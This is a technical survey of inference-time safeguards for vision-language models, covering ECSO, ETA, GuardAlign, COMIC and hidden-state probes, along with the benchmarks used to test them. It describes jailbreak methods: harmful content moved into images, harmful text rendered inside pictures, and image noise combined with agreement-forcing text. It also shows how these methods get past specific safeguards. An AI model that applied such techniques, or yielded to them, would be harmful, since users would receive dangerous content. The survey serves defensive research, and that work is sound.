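# Reading images for danger at inference time: keeping vision-language models safe while they answer

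## Why an image can undo a model's safety training

A vision-language model combines a language model with an image encoder so that it can take an image and a written request and answer in text. Assistants that answer questions about photographs use these models, as do some robots that plan their actions from a camera feed. Developers train the models to refuse harmful requests, but this training works much better when the harm is in the text than when it is in the image. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Xiao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot experiment with Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model with about 8 billion parameters. The model gave safe answers in 98.3% of cases when the harmful cue was in the text and in 53.3% when it was in the image.

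A developer can respond by retraining the model on dangerous images. Inference-time alignment avoids that expense by leaving the model's weights unchanged and adjusting its input, internal states or choice of words while it runs.

### From pixels to an answer

The image encoder first turns the picture into a set of vectors, roughly one for each small patch. Many models borrow this encoder from CLIP, a separate model trained to match images with captions. A smaller network called the connector then projects these vectors into the space of the language model's word embeddings, the vectors that represent pieces of text. The projected vectors are called visual tokens, and the language model processes them alongside the tokens of the written request, as Ding, Li and Zhang (2024) explain in *ETA*.

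Text tokens come from a fixed vocabulary, so the language model's text training covered only a finite set of word embeddings. Visual tokens, however, can fall anywhere in the embedding space, including places where there is no word embedding.

The model then runs prefill, a single pass over the whole image and request before it writes anything. Each layer of the network produces a new vector for every token, called the token's hidden state. A token can draw only on the tokens before it. When the image comes first, as it usually does, the hidden states of the visual tokens therefore cannot depend on the request. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) confirmed this in *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*. When they swapped one request for another of the same length in Qwen3-VL-8B and SmolVLM2-2.2B, the visual states did not change at any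 layer. The last token of the prompt is the first whose hidden state can reflect both the scene and the request.

Decoding is the writing itself, one token at a time. The probability of a whole answer is a product:

P(answer) = P(y₁ | image, request) × P(y₂ | y₁, image, request) × P(y₃ | y₁, y₂, image, request) × …

Every token conditions the ones after it, so the opening words of an answer go a long way towards settling the rest.

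### What safety training covers

Safety training teaches a language model to decline harmful requests. Developers either show it good answers to copy or train it with rewards derived from human preferences. Most of this training uses text because developers build the language model first and add images later. LLaVA's developers, for example, started this widely used open family from a finished language model, attached an image encoder, and then fine-tuned the combination on image-and-text examples meant to teach it to talk about pictures. Repeating the safety training with images requires a large, carefully labelled collection of dangerous image-request pairs, and Ding and colleagues note that it can also reduce the model's general ability.

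Some developers include images in safety training anyway, with uneven results. Llama-3.2-11B-Vision had such training. In tests by Ding and colleagues, it gave unsafe answers to 7.2% of the harmful requests in a general set called SPA-VL, compared with 46.0% for the older LLaVA-1.5-7B. But when the harmful request appeared as text inside the image, Llama still answered unsafely 41.6% of the time.

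### Three places where harm can lie

The harmful part of a request may be in the image rather than the text. For example, a request can refer to a dangerous object as "this product" and show it in a photograph instead of naming it. Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025) report in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs* that moving harmful content from the text into the image raised attack success on LLaVA-1.5-13B by 28.36%. Attack success is the share of harmful requests that the model does not refuse.

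The danger may also be in words written inside the image. The model can read these words well enough to follow them, but it receives them as visual tokens, and it learned to refuse using text tokens.

The hardest case is a combination of image and text in which neither looks harmful alone. Zhang and colleagues give the example of someone who shows a model some food and asks, "how do I serve this dish?" The question is harmless if the food is fresh, but if it is spoiled, a cheerful answer could make people ill. Asking for a description of the same spoiled dish is harmless. They point out that a safeguard that reads only the image refuses the harmless description, while one that reads only the text allows the dangerous serving advice. *Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* (2024), which introduced the SIUO test set of such cases, lists three things a model must do to handle them: combine image and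 text into one meaning, have the relevant knowledge (here, that spoiled food makes people sick), and reason from the two to a safe reply.

Xiao and colleagues tested four open models on HoliSafe, a test set that sorts its cases by whether the text and the image are each harmful on their own. The figures are attack success rates in percent.

| Model | Harmless text, harmless image | Harmless text, harmful image | Harmful text, harmless image | Both harmful |
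|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 56.7 | 92.5 | 33.3 | 27.1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 82.2 | 96.7 | 52.2 | 41.3 |
| InternVL2-8B | 79.5 | 92.2 | 52.7 | 40.9 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 91.1 | 99.8 | 79.6 | 75.7 |

All four models do worst when a harmless sentence accompanies a harmful picture and best when both are harmful. The columns contain different requests, so the gaps between them only roughly measure the image's effect, but the ordering is the same in every row.

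A model can give an unsafe answer because it missed the danger in the image or because it recognized the danger but did not treat it as a concern. Xiao and colleagues manually sorted 200 unsafe answers from Qwen3-VL-8B. They found that 37% ignored the risky content, while the other 63% addressed it without raising any concern. One answer correctly identified a firearm and then gave advice about swapping its parts. The analysis covers only one model and relies on manual sorting, and answers only partly reveal what happened inside the network. Still, the results suggest that better image recognition alone would leave most of these failures in place.

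### The nearest-word experiment

Ding and colleagues trace the problem to the visual tokens. They argue that the language model learned to refuse by training on word embeddings, and that visual tokens fall outside the region this training covered. To test this, they replaced each visual token with the word embedding that had the highest cosine similarity to it, so the language model received a string of real words instead of the image. In the examples they print, offensive images turned into related harmful words.

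On the 265 harmful requests in the SPA-VL test set, unsafe answers from LLaVA-1.5-7B fell from 122 (46.04%) to 104 (39.25%), a drop usually cited as "7%". The rates for three other models fell by between 6 and 16 percentage points, with the largest drop in LLaVA-1.5-13B. On 100 cases sampled from another safety set, VLSafe, unsafe answers from LLaVA-1.5-7B fell much further, from 78 to 40.

The effect goes in the same direction across four models and two test sets, which supports the view that the form of harmful content matters. The results only weakly support the paper's stronger claim that continuous visual tokens are the primary cause, because 104 of 122 unsafe answers on the main test remained after the swap. The swap also removes most of the detail in the picture, so some answers may have become harmless only because the model could no longer tell what the question was about. Checking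 how well the altered model still answered ordinary questions about the same images would help separate the two effects.

There are several explanations, and more than one could be true of the same model. Zou and colleagues argue that adding an image shifts the model's hidden states towards the region that safe text requests occupy, so the model treats a harmful request as safe. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Aware Safety Augmentation*, find that the parts of the network that matter most for refusal are in its early layers, before the middle layers where the model works out what the input means. Visual fine-tuning may also weaken the original safety training, although Zou and colleagues cite studies that found this loss to be small.

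### "Semantic interpretation" and "real-time"

Semantic interpretation means working out what an image implies for the safety of a particular request. For a photo of spoiled food on a plate, this means recognising the spoilage and concluding that a request to serve the food is unsafe but a request to describe it is not. Many safeguards only recognise the hazard, which may be enough when an image is dangerous whatever the question.

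A real-time check runs while the model is handling the request, early enough to change the answer the user receives. The time these checks add varies enormously. Zhang and colleagues measured Qwen3-VL-8B on a single Nvidia H20 processor, where prefill took about 68 milliseconds. A linear probe, a classifier that computes a weighted sum over a hidden state the model has already produced, added 0.234 milliseconds. Running the model a second time with a safety question took 95.82 milliseconds, longer than the prefill.

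### Test sets and measures

Researchers in this field often use the same five test sets. The descriptions of SPA-VL, MM-SafetyBench and FigStep below come from Ding and colleagues, and the count for VLGuard comes from the audit by Zhang and colleagues. MSSBench comes from *Multimodal Situational Safety* by Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024).

| Test set | What it holds | Size |
|---|---|---|
| SPA-VL | Harmful requests about images, with a separate half that tests helpfulness | 265 harmful and 265 helpfulness cases in the test portion |
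| MM-SafetyBench | Generated images of harmful content, often with a harmful phrase written underneath; the request contains no explicit harm | 1,680 cases in 13 categories |
| FigStep | Harmful text on a white background, with a request to supply the steps | About 500 images |
| VLGuard | Harmful content in the image or in the instruction | 1,558 image-request records over 999 images |
| MSSBench | Everyday requests paired with scenes that make them safe or unsafe | 1,960 pairs, half safe: 1,200 for a chat assistant, 760 for a household robot |

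Researchers make some of these harder with deliberate attacks, such as adding a computed noise pattern to the image or a sentence to the request that pushes the model to begin by agreeing. With both attacks combined, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered unsafely 97.5% of the time.

MSSBench is the closest benchmark to the spoiled dish example. In 2024 Zhou and colleagues found that models answered whatever the scene. LLaVA-1.6 responded correctly to 99.1% of the safe chat cases but only 1.7% of the unsafe ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model they tried, reached 43.5% on the unsafe cases. Barrios and Barrios (2026), in *What Does a Safety Label Measure?*, tested newer models, and Claude Opus 5.5 got 82.5% of the unsafe cases right and 88.4% overall. Their test asked for a verdict of safe or unsafe, which is easier than spotting a danger nobody has mentioned, so comparing the two sets of scores doesn't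 show progress on one task. A rule that used only image size, calling any image over 640 pixels on its longest side unsafe, scored 82.3%.

The same study shows that a model's verdict on a scene can differ greatly from the answer it gives. Barrios and Barrios gave two small open models 150 pairs of scenes with ordinary requests and no safety instruction. Qwen3.5-2B warned of some risk in 55% of the unsafe scenes and 45% of the safe ones. LFM2.5-VL-3B warned in about a quarter of each.

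Two common measures, the unsafe response rate and the attack success rate, can give different results for the same model. The unsafe response rate is the share of test requests that get an answer judged unsafe, usually by another language model. Papers often calculate the attack success rate by searching answers for refusal phrases such as "I cannot". A harmless answer without such a phrase then counts as a successful attack, while a harmful answer that includes the word "illegal" can count as a refusal. For LLaVA-1.5-7B on the same SPA-VL requests, Ding and colleagues report an unsafe rate of 46.04% and an attack success rate of 72.45%. Comparing two papers therefore requires knowing which measure each one used.

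A model that refuses everything scores well on both measures, so they need to be paired with a measure of over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. The safe half of MSSBench provides one. *Steering Multimodal Large Language Models Decoding for Context-Aware Safety* (2025) describes MOSSBench as testing only over-refusal, with benign requests and images that tend to provoke refusals.

AUROC is the usual measure for safeguards that produce a score. It is the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe case scores above a randomly chosen safe one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. A safeguard with a good AUROC can still make poor decisions if its cut-off is badly chosen. Qwen3.5-2B reached an AUROC of 0.859 on the chat half of MSSBench, but its own verdicts were right only 69.8% of the time.

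### What a builder has to decide

The first decision is what the safeguard reads. It can read the picture through an outside model such as CLIP, a caption, the vision-language model's own hidden states, or the answer as it is generated. Each option misses something. A check on the picture alone can detect the spoiled food but not what the user wants to do with it. If a model that cannot see the image checks only the answer, it would miss the spoiled food and find a harmless-looking paragraph about garnish.

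The information available to a safeguard depends on when it runs. Before prefill, it has only the raw input. During prefill, if the image comes before the text, the visual tokens encode the scene but not the request, so a safeguard that needs both can't run before the last token of the prompt. During decoding, it can also use the words generated so far, but some of them may have already reached the user.

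A safeguard can then respond by refusing outright, adding a warning, changing the model's hidden states to make it more cautious, or picking a safer sentence from several candidates. For the spoiled dish, a flat refusal would be safe but not much use, because the person needs to know that the food has gone off.

The builder also has to decide how much delay to accept, and on which requests. A check that runs every time slows down every user, nearly all of whom are asking something harmless. Running a slow check only on requests that a fast one has flagged makes fewer users wait for it, but any harmful request the fast check misses never reaches the slow one.

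## Checking the image with captions and CLIP scores

A safeguard can work without inspecting the vision-language model's internals. It can turn the image into text, compare the image with a description of harm, hide part of the image, or check a draft answer before the user sees it. ECSO, ETA and GuardAlign combine these steps in increasingly elaborate ways, and each later method tries to fix faults in the one before it.

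### Answering from a caption

ECSO, short for "Eyes Closed, Safety On", has a model try again without the image when its answer looks unsafe. The idea came from a comparison. *Eyes Closed, Safety On* (Gou, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested five open models (LLaVA-1.5-7B, ShareGPT4V-7B, mPLUG-Owl2-7B, Qwen-VL-Chat and InternLM-XComposer-7B) on 1,110 harmful written requests from VLSafe, each paired with a harmless picture that a model did not need in order to answer. With the picture attached, every model except Qwen-VL-Chat gave a harmless answer only about 20% of the time. Without it, all five gave harmless answers close to 100% of the time.

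The models were also good at recognising unsafe answers. Gou and colleagues collected 1,000 answers from LLaVA-1.5-7B, half of them unsafe, and asked each model to sort them. LLaVA-1.5-7B and ShareGPT4V-7B got more than 95% right, and seeing the image made little difference. ECSO puts the two findings together in four steps:

1. The model answers the request as usual, with the image.
2. The model looks at the image, the request and its own answer, and says yes or no to whether the answer is "harmful, unsafe and unethical". If it says no, the user gets the answer.
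3. If it says yes, the model writes a caption of the image, with the request in front of it so that the caption covers what the user asked about.
4. The model answers the request again from the caption alone, under an instruction to be harmless and ethical.

Suppose an image contains the words "hack into someone's bank account" and the user asks for the steps. The caption reproduces the phrase as ordinary text, and the language model refuses it as it would a typed request.

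ECSO raised the share of harmless answers from LLaVA-1.5-7B by 37.6 percentage points, to 86.4%, on eight categories of MM-SafetyBench. The test images were generated pictures with the harmful phrase written underneath. The paper gives the starting average as 32.1%, but its eight category figures average 48.8%, which fits the 37.6-point gain. Gou and colleagues left out the other five categories because even text-only language models did badly on them. ECSO relies on the language model's own safety training, so it can't do much where that training is weak.

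On VLSafe the gain was 71.3 points. In another test, they kept the image at step 4, next to the caption, and 85.6% of answers were still harmless, against 91.8% without it. So about 65 of the 71 points must have come from catching the bad answer and asking again more carefully. Removing the image mattered more on MM-SafetyBench, where the harmful content is in the image.

Captions lose detail from the image. In one example, a user asks about the positions of two elephants. The model answered correctly when the caption was written with the question in mind and gave the positions, but incorrectly when a generic caption left them out. On MMBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about images, ShareGPT4V-7B scored 66.5 on its own, 66.1 with ECSO and 65.8 with generic captions.

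These losses look small mainly because ECSO rarely reaches the caption step on harmless questions. LLaVA-1.5-7B wrongly flagged about 1% of them or fewer, depending on the test set. The highest rate was 4.59%, from Qwen-VL-Chat. When a harmless question is flagged, the user can lose much more than the average implies, because a gauge reading, the small print on a medicine label or a spot of mould reaches the final answer only if the caption mentions it. Even so, on the same test LLaVA-1.5-7B scored higher with the caption steps (64.18) than when it refused every request it had flagged (63.83).

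ECSO also does little against a deliberate attack. When Ding and colleagues tested it on LLaVA-1.5-7B with the combined image-and-text attack described earlier, unsafe answers fell only from 97.5% to 95.0%. When they kept ECSO's self-judgement but replaced steps 3 and 4 with their own way of rewriting the answer, the rate fell to 25.0%. The model had evidently flagged most of its unsafe answers, so the problem was the second attempt. Step 4 removes the image but repeats the user's request word for word, including the sentence that pushes the model to agree.

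### Two scores that must agree

ETA ("Evaluating Then Aligning") keeps the image and replaces the model's self-judgement with two outside scorers, one that scores only the image and one that scores only the draft answer.

The image scorer is CLIP, which gives a picture and a sentence similar vectors when the two match. ETA compares every image with one fixed sentence, which states that the image contains unsafe, pornographic, violent, political, physically harmful, illegal or private content:

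image score = max(cos(CLIP(image), CLIP(sentence)), 0)

An image counts as unsafe if it scores 0.16 or more. Ding and colleagues chose this cut-off after scoring 100 pictures from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and 100 from MM-SafetyBench. The two groups' scores barely overlapped, but some of the gap could reflect the pictures' style rather than their safety, because the MM-SafetyBench images are generated and often have text underneath.

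ETA checks the draft answer with ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, a reward model trained to score the quality of text. A reward model normally reads a question and a reply. When the question sounds innocent and the harm is in the picture, a harmful answer looks like a better reply than a refusal. ETA therefore replaces the user's question with a fixed instruction to respond without any safety issues. The instruction also includes scoring rules: low for help with harmful activities, high for a refusal with useful advice, and high for any answer of a single word, number or phrase. The last rule protects short factual answers. ETA treats a draft as unsafe if it scores 0.06 or less.

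ETA intervenes only when both scores indicate danger, and otherwise the user gets the draft unchanged. Ding and colleagues compared this rule with the alternatives on LLaVA-1.5-7B. All figures are percentages. TextVQA is a set of harmless questions about text in images.

| When the safeguard steps in | Unsafe answers on SPA-VL | Correct answers on TextVQA | Wrong alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 46.04 | 58.20 | – |
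| Image score is unsafe | 12.45 | 55.52 | 4.44 |
| Draft score is unsafe | 13.21 | 57.57 | 1.76 |
| Either is unsafe | 11.70 | 55.11 | 5.98 |
| Both are unsafe (ETA) | 16.98 | 58.15 | 0.34 |

Requiring agreement lets through 45 unsafe answers out of 265, compared with 33 for the image score alone, but it cuts false alarms by a factor of about thirteen. This trade makes sense for a general assistant because most of its users ask harmless questions. A service that expects many hostile users might prefer one of the stricter rules.

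The agreement rule also helps when an alarming picture comes with a harmless request. In one example, the image shows a car used as a weapon and the user asks how to prevent such crimes. The draft gives sensible advice about policing and public awareness, so it passes the reward model and reaches the user regardless of the image's CLIP score.

### Choosing the answer sentence by sentence

When both scores are unsafe, ETA discards the draft and starts a new answer with the words "As an AI assistant,". These words make a cautious continuation more likely, but the caution often doesn't last. Ding and colleagues found that many answers began with a refusal, then used a word such as "However" and supplied the harmful content.

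The opening words of an answer also matter. When a user posing as a master thief asked how to defeat car alarms, an answer that began with "I cannot" went on to discuss which cars thieves target and how they get in, while one that began with "As an AI assistant" gave advice on protecting cars.

To keep the rest of the answer safe, ETA has the model write five candidates for the next sentence, keeps the one with the highest score, and repeats until the answer is finished. The score for a candidate at sentence i is:

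score = α × CLIP(image, sentence i) + reward(answer up to and including sentence i)

The CLIP term scores sentences higher when they are about the picture, which counters generic refusals. The reward term scores safety. The weight on the CLIP term, α, is 0 for the first sentence, so only safety counts there, and 1/i after that.

In an invented example, candidate A for the third sentence has a CLIP similarity of 0.27 and a reward of 0.10, while candidate B has 0.18 and 0.12. A scores 0.27/3 + 0.10 = 0.19 and B scores 0.18/3 + 0.12 = 0.18, so ETA picks A, the more relevant and slightly less safe sentence. With the same values at the tenth sentence, A scores 0.127 and B scores 0.138, so ETA picks B. Safety counts for more relative to relevance as the answer gets longer, which suits refusals that go wrong later on.

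ETA works with sentences rather than whole answers partly because CLIP accepts at most 77 tokens of text. Ding and colleagues also report that both scorers are more accurate on single sentences.

They then removed parts of this procedure on LLaVA-1.5-7B. GPT-4-Turbo supplied the helpfulness ratings, on a scale of 1 to 10.

| What ETA does after both scores are unsafe | Unsafe answers on SPA-VL (%) | Helpfulness |
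|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.04 | 7.64 |
| Sentence search, no prefix | 32.08 | 8.10 |
| Prefix, no search | 30.94 | 8.25 |
| Prefix and search, reward term only | 16.60 | 8.38 |
| Prefix and search, both terms | 16.98 | 8.50 |

Out of 265 harmful requests, the prefix alone removes 40 unsafe answers and the search alone removes 37. Together they remove 77, the sum of the two, so their effects don't seem to overlap. Adding the CLIP term results in one more unsafe answer but makes the replies slightly more useful.

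ETA works far better than ECSO against the combined image-and-text attack, reducing LLaVA-1.5-7B's unsafe answer rate to 22.5%. But ECSO did better on FigStep's pictures of harmful text, where LLaVA-1.5-13B answered unsafely 15.0% of the time with ECSO and 22.6% with ETA.

### Comparing patches with phrasings of harm

Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) begin *GuardAlign* with two criticisms of ETA. First, the CLIP scores of safe and unsafe images overlap on SPA-VL, so any cut-off lets some dangerous images through. A single score for the whole image also mixes a small weapon with the room around it. Second, the safety prefix loses influence inside the network. In LLaVA, other tokens' attention to the prefix falls from layer to layer.

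GuardAlign divides the image into patches and compares each one with phrasings of eight categories of harm, ten per category. The categories are much like those in ETA's sentence. CLIP encodes every patch and phrasing, and the distance between a patch and a phrasing is 1 minus their cosine similarity.

Optimal transport then finds the cheapest way to match all the patches with all the phrasings at once. Imagine each patch as a pile of sand and each phrasing as a hole. The weight of a patch sets the size of its pile, the weight of a phrasing sets the size of its hole, and both sets of weights add up to 1. All the sand has to go into the holes, and each hole must end up exactly full. The score of a patch is the total cost of moving its own sand:

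score(patch m) = sum over all phrasings n of [sand moved from m to n] × [1 − cos(m, n)]

GuardAlign repeats this for each of the eight categories and adds up the results. It blacks out any patch that scores 0.42 or less and passes the rest of the picture to the model.

### Two patches and two phrasings

Take an invented picture with one patch showing a knife and another showing a wall, and a single category with two phrasings of equal weight. The matching costs are:

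| | Phrasing 1 | Phrasing 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Knife | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Wall | 0.90 | 0.85 |

Each patch has a weight of 0.5. The optimal transport plan assigns all of the knife's weight to phrasing 1 and all of the wall's to phrasing 2. The knife scores 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.35 and the wall scores 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.425. With a cut-off of 0.42, GuardAlign correctly masks the knife and leaves the wall.

The real method does not give patches equal weights. It sets them by entropy, which measures how evenly a patch's match is spread over the eight categories. Entropy is 0 when a patch matches only one category and about 2.08 when it matches all eight equally. Zhu and colleagues write that low-entropy patches, the more confident matches, receive higher weights. The formula they print does the opposite:

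weight(patch m) = exp(entropy of m) / sum of exp(entropy) over all patches

Suppose the knife has an entropy of 0.50 and the wall 1.89. The printed formula gives the knife a weight of 0.2 and the wall 0.8. Following the description in words, with the sign of the entropy reversed, gives the knife 0.8 and the wall 0.2. The cheapest plans then lead to these scores:

| Patch weights | Knife score | Wall score | Masked patch |
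|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.35 | 0.425 | Knife |
| As in the printed formula | 0.14 | 0.695 | Knife |
| As described in words | 0.59 | 0.17 | Wall |

GuardAlign, if built as described, would black out the wall and show the model the knife. All of a patch's weight has to be moved, so its score equals that weight times its average transport cost. A patch with a large weight therefore scores high and escapes the mask even if it closely resembles harmful content.

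The printed formula gets this example right, but partly for the wrong reason. The weights differ by a factor of four, while the costs run only from 0.70 to 0.90, so the weights largely decide which patch gets darkened. A harmless patch that resembles one category more than the others also gets a small weight, because the list has no category for "none of these". Dividing each score by the patch's weight would fix the ordering. The knife would then score 0.70 and the wall 0.87 under the printed formula, or 0.74 and 0.85 under the described one. The cut-off would also need resetting.

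Another problem with the cut-off is that each patch's share shrinks as the number of patches grows, because the weights add up to 1. If the cosine similarities are around 0.2, sixteen equally weighted patches would each score about 0.40 over the eight categories, and GuardAlign would mask the whole picture. The working code must rescale the scores somewhere, unless it uses very few patches.

The phrasings are also odd, because most are questions about content moderation rather than descriptions of harm. Examples include how often organizations update their detection algorithms and how lighting affects what an image reveals. CLIP learned from captions, so a phrase such as "a person holding a knife" would seem better to compare a patch with. Zhu and colleagues nevertheless report that their scores separate safe from unsafe patches much more clearly than plain cosine similarity does.

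The GuardAlign paper also offers a proof that optimal transport makes no more classification errors than cosine similarity, but the proof is invalid. It derives an upper limit on each method's errors, then in the last step treats the upper limit for cosine similarity as a lower limit. A method with a higher upper limit can still make fewer errors. The support for GuardAlign therefore comes from its test results.

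### Keeping the prefix in view

Masking deals only with the image, so GuardAlign also adds a safety prefix to the written request. The prefix is longer than ETA's and specifies that the answer should be harmless, ethical, legal and responsible. In the middle layers of the network, where image and text mix most, GuardAlign then strengthens the attention from the request's words to the prefix. It does this only where a word and a prefix token already match to some degree, and it strengthens attention most for the strongest matches.

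A builder should check where the prefix goes. It refers to the question "above", which suggests that it comes after the request. If it does, the words of the request can't attend to it.

Unlike ETA, GuardAlign does not write a draft and check it. The table below gives the unsafe response rates, in percent, that Zhu and colleagues report on SPA-VL.

| Model | No safeguard | ECSO | ETA | GuardAlign |
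|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 46.04 | 23.40 | 16.98 | 10.31 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 40.75 | 15.47 | 15.09 | 11.36 |
| InternVL-Chat-1.0-7B | 46.79 | 28.68 | 16.98 | 12.58 |
| InternLM-XComposer-2.5-7B | 27.55 | 19.62 | 13.96 | 8.26 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 23.02 | 17.69 | 11.32 | 8.92 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 15.85 | 13.56 | 6.79 | 5.21 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 7.17 | 6.58 | 2.64 | 1.25 |

GuardAlign has the lowest rate of unsafe answers for every model. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the drop from 16.98% to 10.31% means about 18 fewer unsafe answers out of 265. The 10.31% doesn't match a whole number of answers, since 27 would be 10.19% and 28 would be 10.57%. Averaging over several runs could explain this, but the paper mentions no repeated runs.

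The method also seems to help models that have already had ordinary safety training. On a version of LLaVA-1.5-7B already fine-tuned for safety, it reduced unsafe answers from 12.96% to 9.37%. Accuracy on harmless image questions did not drop, and on VQAv2, a standard set of these questions, LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy rose from 78.51% to 79.21%.

It is harder to tell which part of GuardAlign lowers the unsafe rate most. Zhu and colleagues report a rate of 46.04% without masking, the prefix or strengthened attention, 32.12% with the prefix and strengthened attention, and 10.31% with all three. They don't report a rate for masking alone. ETA's short prefix, with no change to attention, reached 30.94% on the same model and test set, so strengthening attention shows no advantage without masking. The comparison is rough because the two prefixes differ in wording and ETA applies its own selectively.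 It still suggests that most of GuardAlign's lead comes from masking, or from masking and the prefix together.

The paper tests detection and masking without the attention change only once, on two commercial models whose internals the researchers could not access. Safety scores rose very slightly on two test sets, from 7.36 to 7.41 and from 7.15 to 7.28 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and by 0.21 and 0.09 for GPT-4V. These scores appear to be on the ten-point scale that the paper uses for larger open models. The commercial models may have had less room to improve than LLaVA-1.5-7B, so the result doesn't show that masking is useless on weaker models. But the small gains make it more important that the ablation has no row for detection and masking alone.

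### The spoiled dish

ETA computes its image score from the image and a fixed sentence, so the mouldy dish from the previous section gets the same score whether the user asks how to serve it or only what is in the picture. GuardAlign's patch scores don't change with the request either. Better patches and cut-offs won't fix this, because the check will still flag both requests or neither. On a test made of such pairs, its AUROC would be exactly 0.5.

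Such a score could still do well on MSSBench, where only the scene changes. A good result there would show that the score distinguishes the scenes, as the image-size rule did, but not whether it depends on the request.

ETA's other check also misses the danger, because its reward model scores the serving advice without the image or the question, and the advice seems harmless on its own. ETA intervenes only when both scores are unsafe, so the user would get the advice even if CLIP had flagged the picture.

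GuardAlign could make matters worse. If a mouldy patch did resemble one of the phrasings of harm, GuardAlign would black it out, and the model would give advice on serving the dish without seeing the spoiled part. Masking suits pictures that carry harmful instructions or offensive content, but when the user needs to be warned about a hazard in the picture, masking removes the evidence for the warning.

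ECSO, the oldest and simplest of the three, has a better chance of catching the problem because at step 2 the model receives the image, the request and the answer together, which is all the information it needs. If the model detects the problem and the caption then mentions the mould, step 4 can produce a proper warning. Neither is certain. The judging test used answers to openly harmful requests, and the small models in the previous section often misjudged everyday scenes. None of the three papers reports results on pairs like the spoiled dish.

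### Judging a request together with its target

COMIC tries to close this gap by identifying what the user wants done and to which part of the image. In *COMIC*, Oaphy, Xiang and colleagues (2026) argue that many harmful requests look innocent until the model works out what they refer to. In one example, the user tells the model to insert a few words from the corner of an image into an unfinished phrase about gathering passwords. Most of the image is harmless and the written request is incomplete, so a check on either one alone finds little wrong.

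COMIC runs before the vision-language model and either forwards the request or blocks it. A set of fixed rules identifies the operation, such as translating, summarising or following a step, and the kind of thing it applies to, such as highlighted text or an object. Text-recognition software and an object detector then list the parts of the image that the user might mean. COMIC keeps the five best matches and estimates a risk for each one in combination with the operation. It forwards the request only if:

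highest of the five risks < risk limit, and evidence quality ≥ quality limit

Using the highest risk stops harmless parts of a picture from diluting a dangerous one. If four regions have a risk of 0.1 and the fifth has 0.9, the average is only 0.26, but COMIC acts on the 0.9. Under the quality condition, it also blocks requests when the text is hard to read or when it can't tell which region the user means. When a request doesn't refer to a particular part of the image, COMIC instead uses a general check of the request and of the text or caption it can extract from the picture.

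Oaphy and colleagues tested COMIC with LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-1.6, MiniGPT-4 (7B) and Qwen-VL. On 500 FigStep cases, attack success fell from 58.58% to 0.08% for LLaVA-1.5 and to 0.11% or less for the other three. On 150 cases from JailBreakV-28K, a broader collection of attacks, attack success was between 2.7% and 3.2%. Another method, Immune, did slightly better on these cases with the two LLaVA models and much worse with the other two.

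Some of the numbers need explaining. A success rate of 0.08% is less than half a case out of 500, where a single success would be 0.2%. Scores on MM-Vet, the paper's only test of harmless requests, rose from 30.3 to 32.1 for LLaVA-1.5 and from 20.0 to 24.9 for MiniGPT-4, but a gate that only forwards or blocks requests can't improve the answers it lets through. Random variation between runs might explain a small rise, but a gain of nearly five points seems large for that.

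COMIC scores the operation and the target together, so in principle it can treat the two requests about the spoiled dish differently. It is unclear whether it would in practice, because the object detector would have to report mouldy food rather than just food, and the fixed rules would have to connect serving it with illness. Those rules check for content that breaks a safety policy, and a plate of old food does not break one. The paper does not test everyday hazards like this. Both attack sets consist of attempts to extract forbidden content, and the paper's examples depend on words written in the image.

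COMIC also judges one region at a time, a limit its developers acknowledge. If a photograph shows a bottle of bleach next to a bottle of ammonia and the user asks how to clean a floor with them, each bottle may be rated low-risk. COMIC uses the highest regional risk, so its overall rating would also be low, even though mixing the two is dangerous.

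## Reading danger from the model's own hidden states

A safeguard can read the hidden states that the model already computes during prefill, instead of sending the image to CLIP or an object detector. SASA applies a trained classifier to these states, HiddenDetect looks for refusal words in them, and SALLIE compares them with stored examples. All three need access to the model's internals, so developers can't use them with a commercial model that only returns text.

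### Training a linear probe

A linear probe is the simplest way to read a hidden state. Building one takes four steps:

1. Collect requests with images and label each one safe or unsafe.
2. Run each request through prefill and save the hidden state of one token at one layer. In a model of about 7 billion parameters, this is typically a list of 4,096 numbers.
3. Fit a weight for each of those numbers, plus a constant, so that unsafe examples score high and safe ones score low.
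4. Choose the score at which the safeguard will act, using labelled requests that played no part in step 3.

The usual method for step 3 is logistic regression, which turns the weighted sum into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the hidden state, w is the list of weights and b is the constant. Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, 1.2 and 0.4, with weights of 2 and −1 and a constant of −1. The sum is 2.4 − 0.4 − 1 = 1, which gives a score of 0.73.

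A probe with 4,096 weights can almost always separate a few hundred training examples perfectly, even if the labels are random. We can tell whether it works only by testing it on requests that were not in its training data.

The safe training examples matter as much as the unsafe ones. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (Hua, Li and colleagues, 2025) retested JailDAM, a detector that learns only from harmless inputs and flags whatever looks unfamiliar. Adding harmless images unlike those it was trained on, such as medical scans, lowered its AUROC from 0.91 to 0.71 and the share of its alarms that were correct from 95% to 57%. JailDAM uses CLIP vectors, but a hidden-state probe trained on too narrow a set of safe requests could fail in the same way.

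Unsafe examples can have gaps too. Hua and colleagues trained detectors on both safe and unsafe inputs, but the detectors missed attacks spread over several turns of conversation until the training set included five to ten such attacks. If the safe and unsafe examples come from different collections, the probe may also learn to tell the collections apart. According to Zhang and colleagues, earlier probe studies commonly fail to rule out this shortcut.

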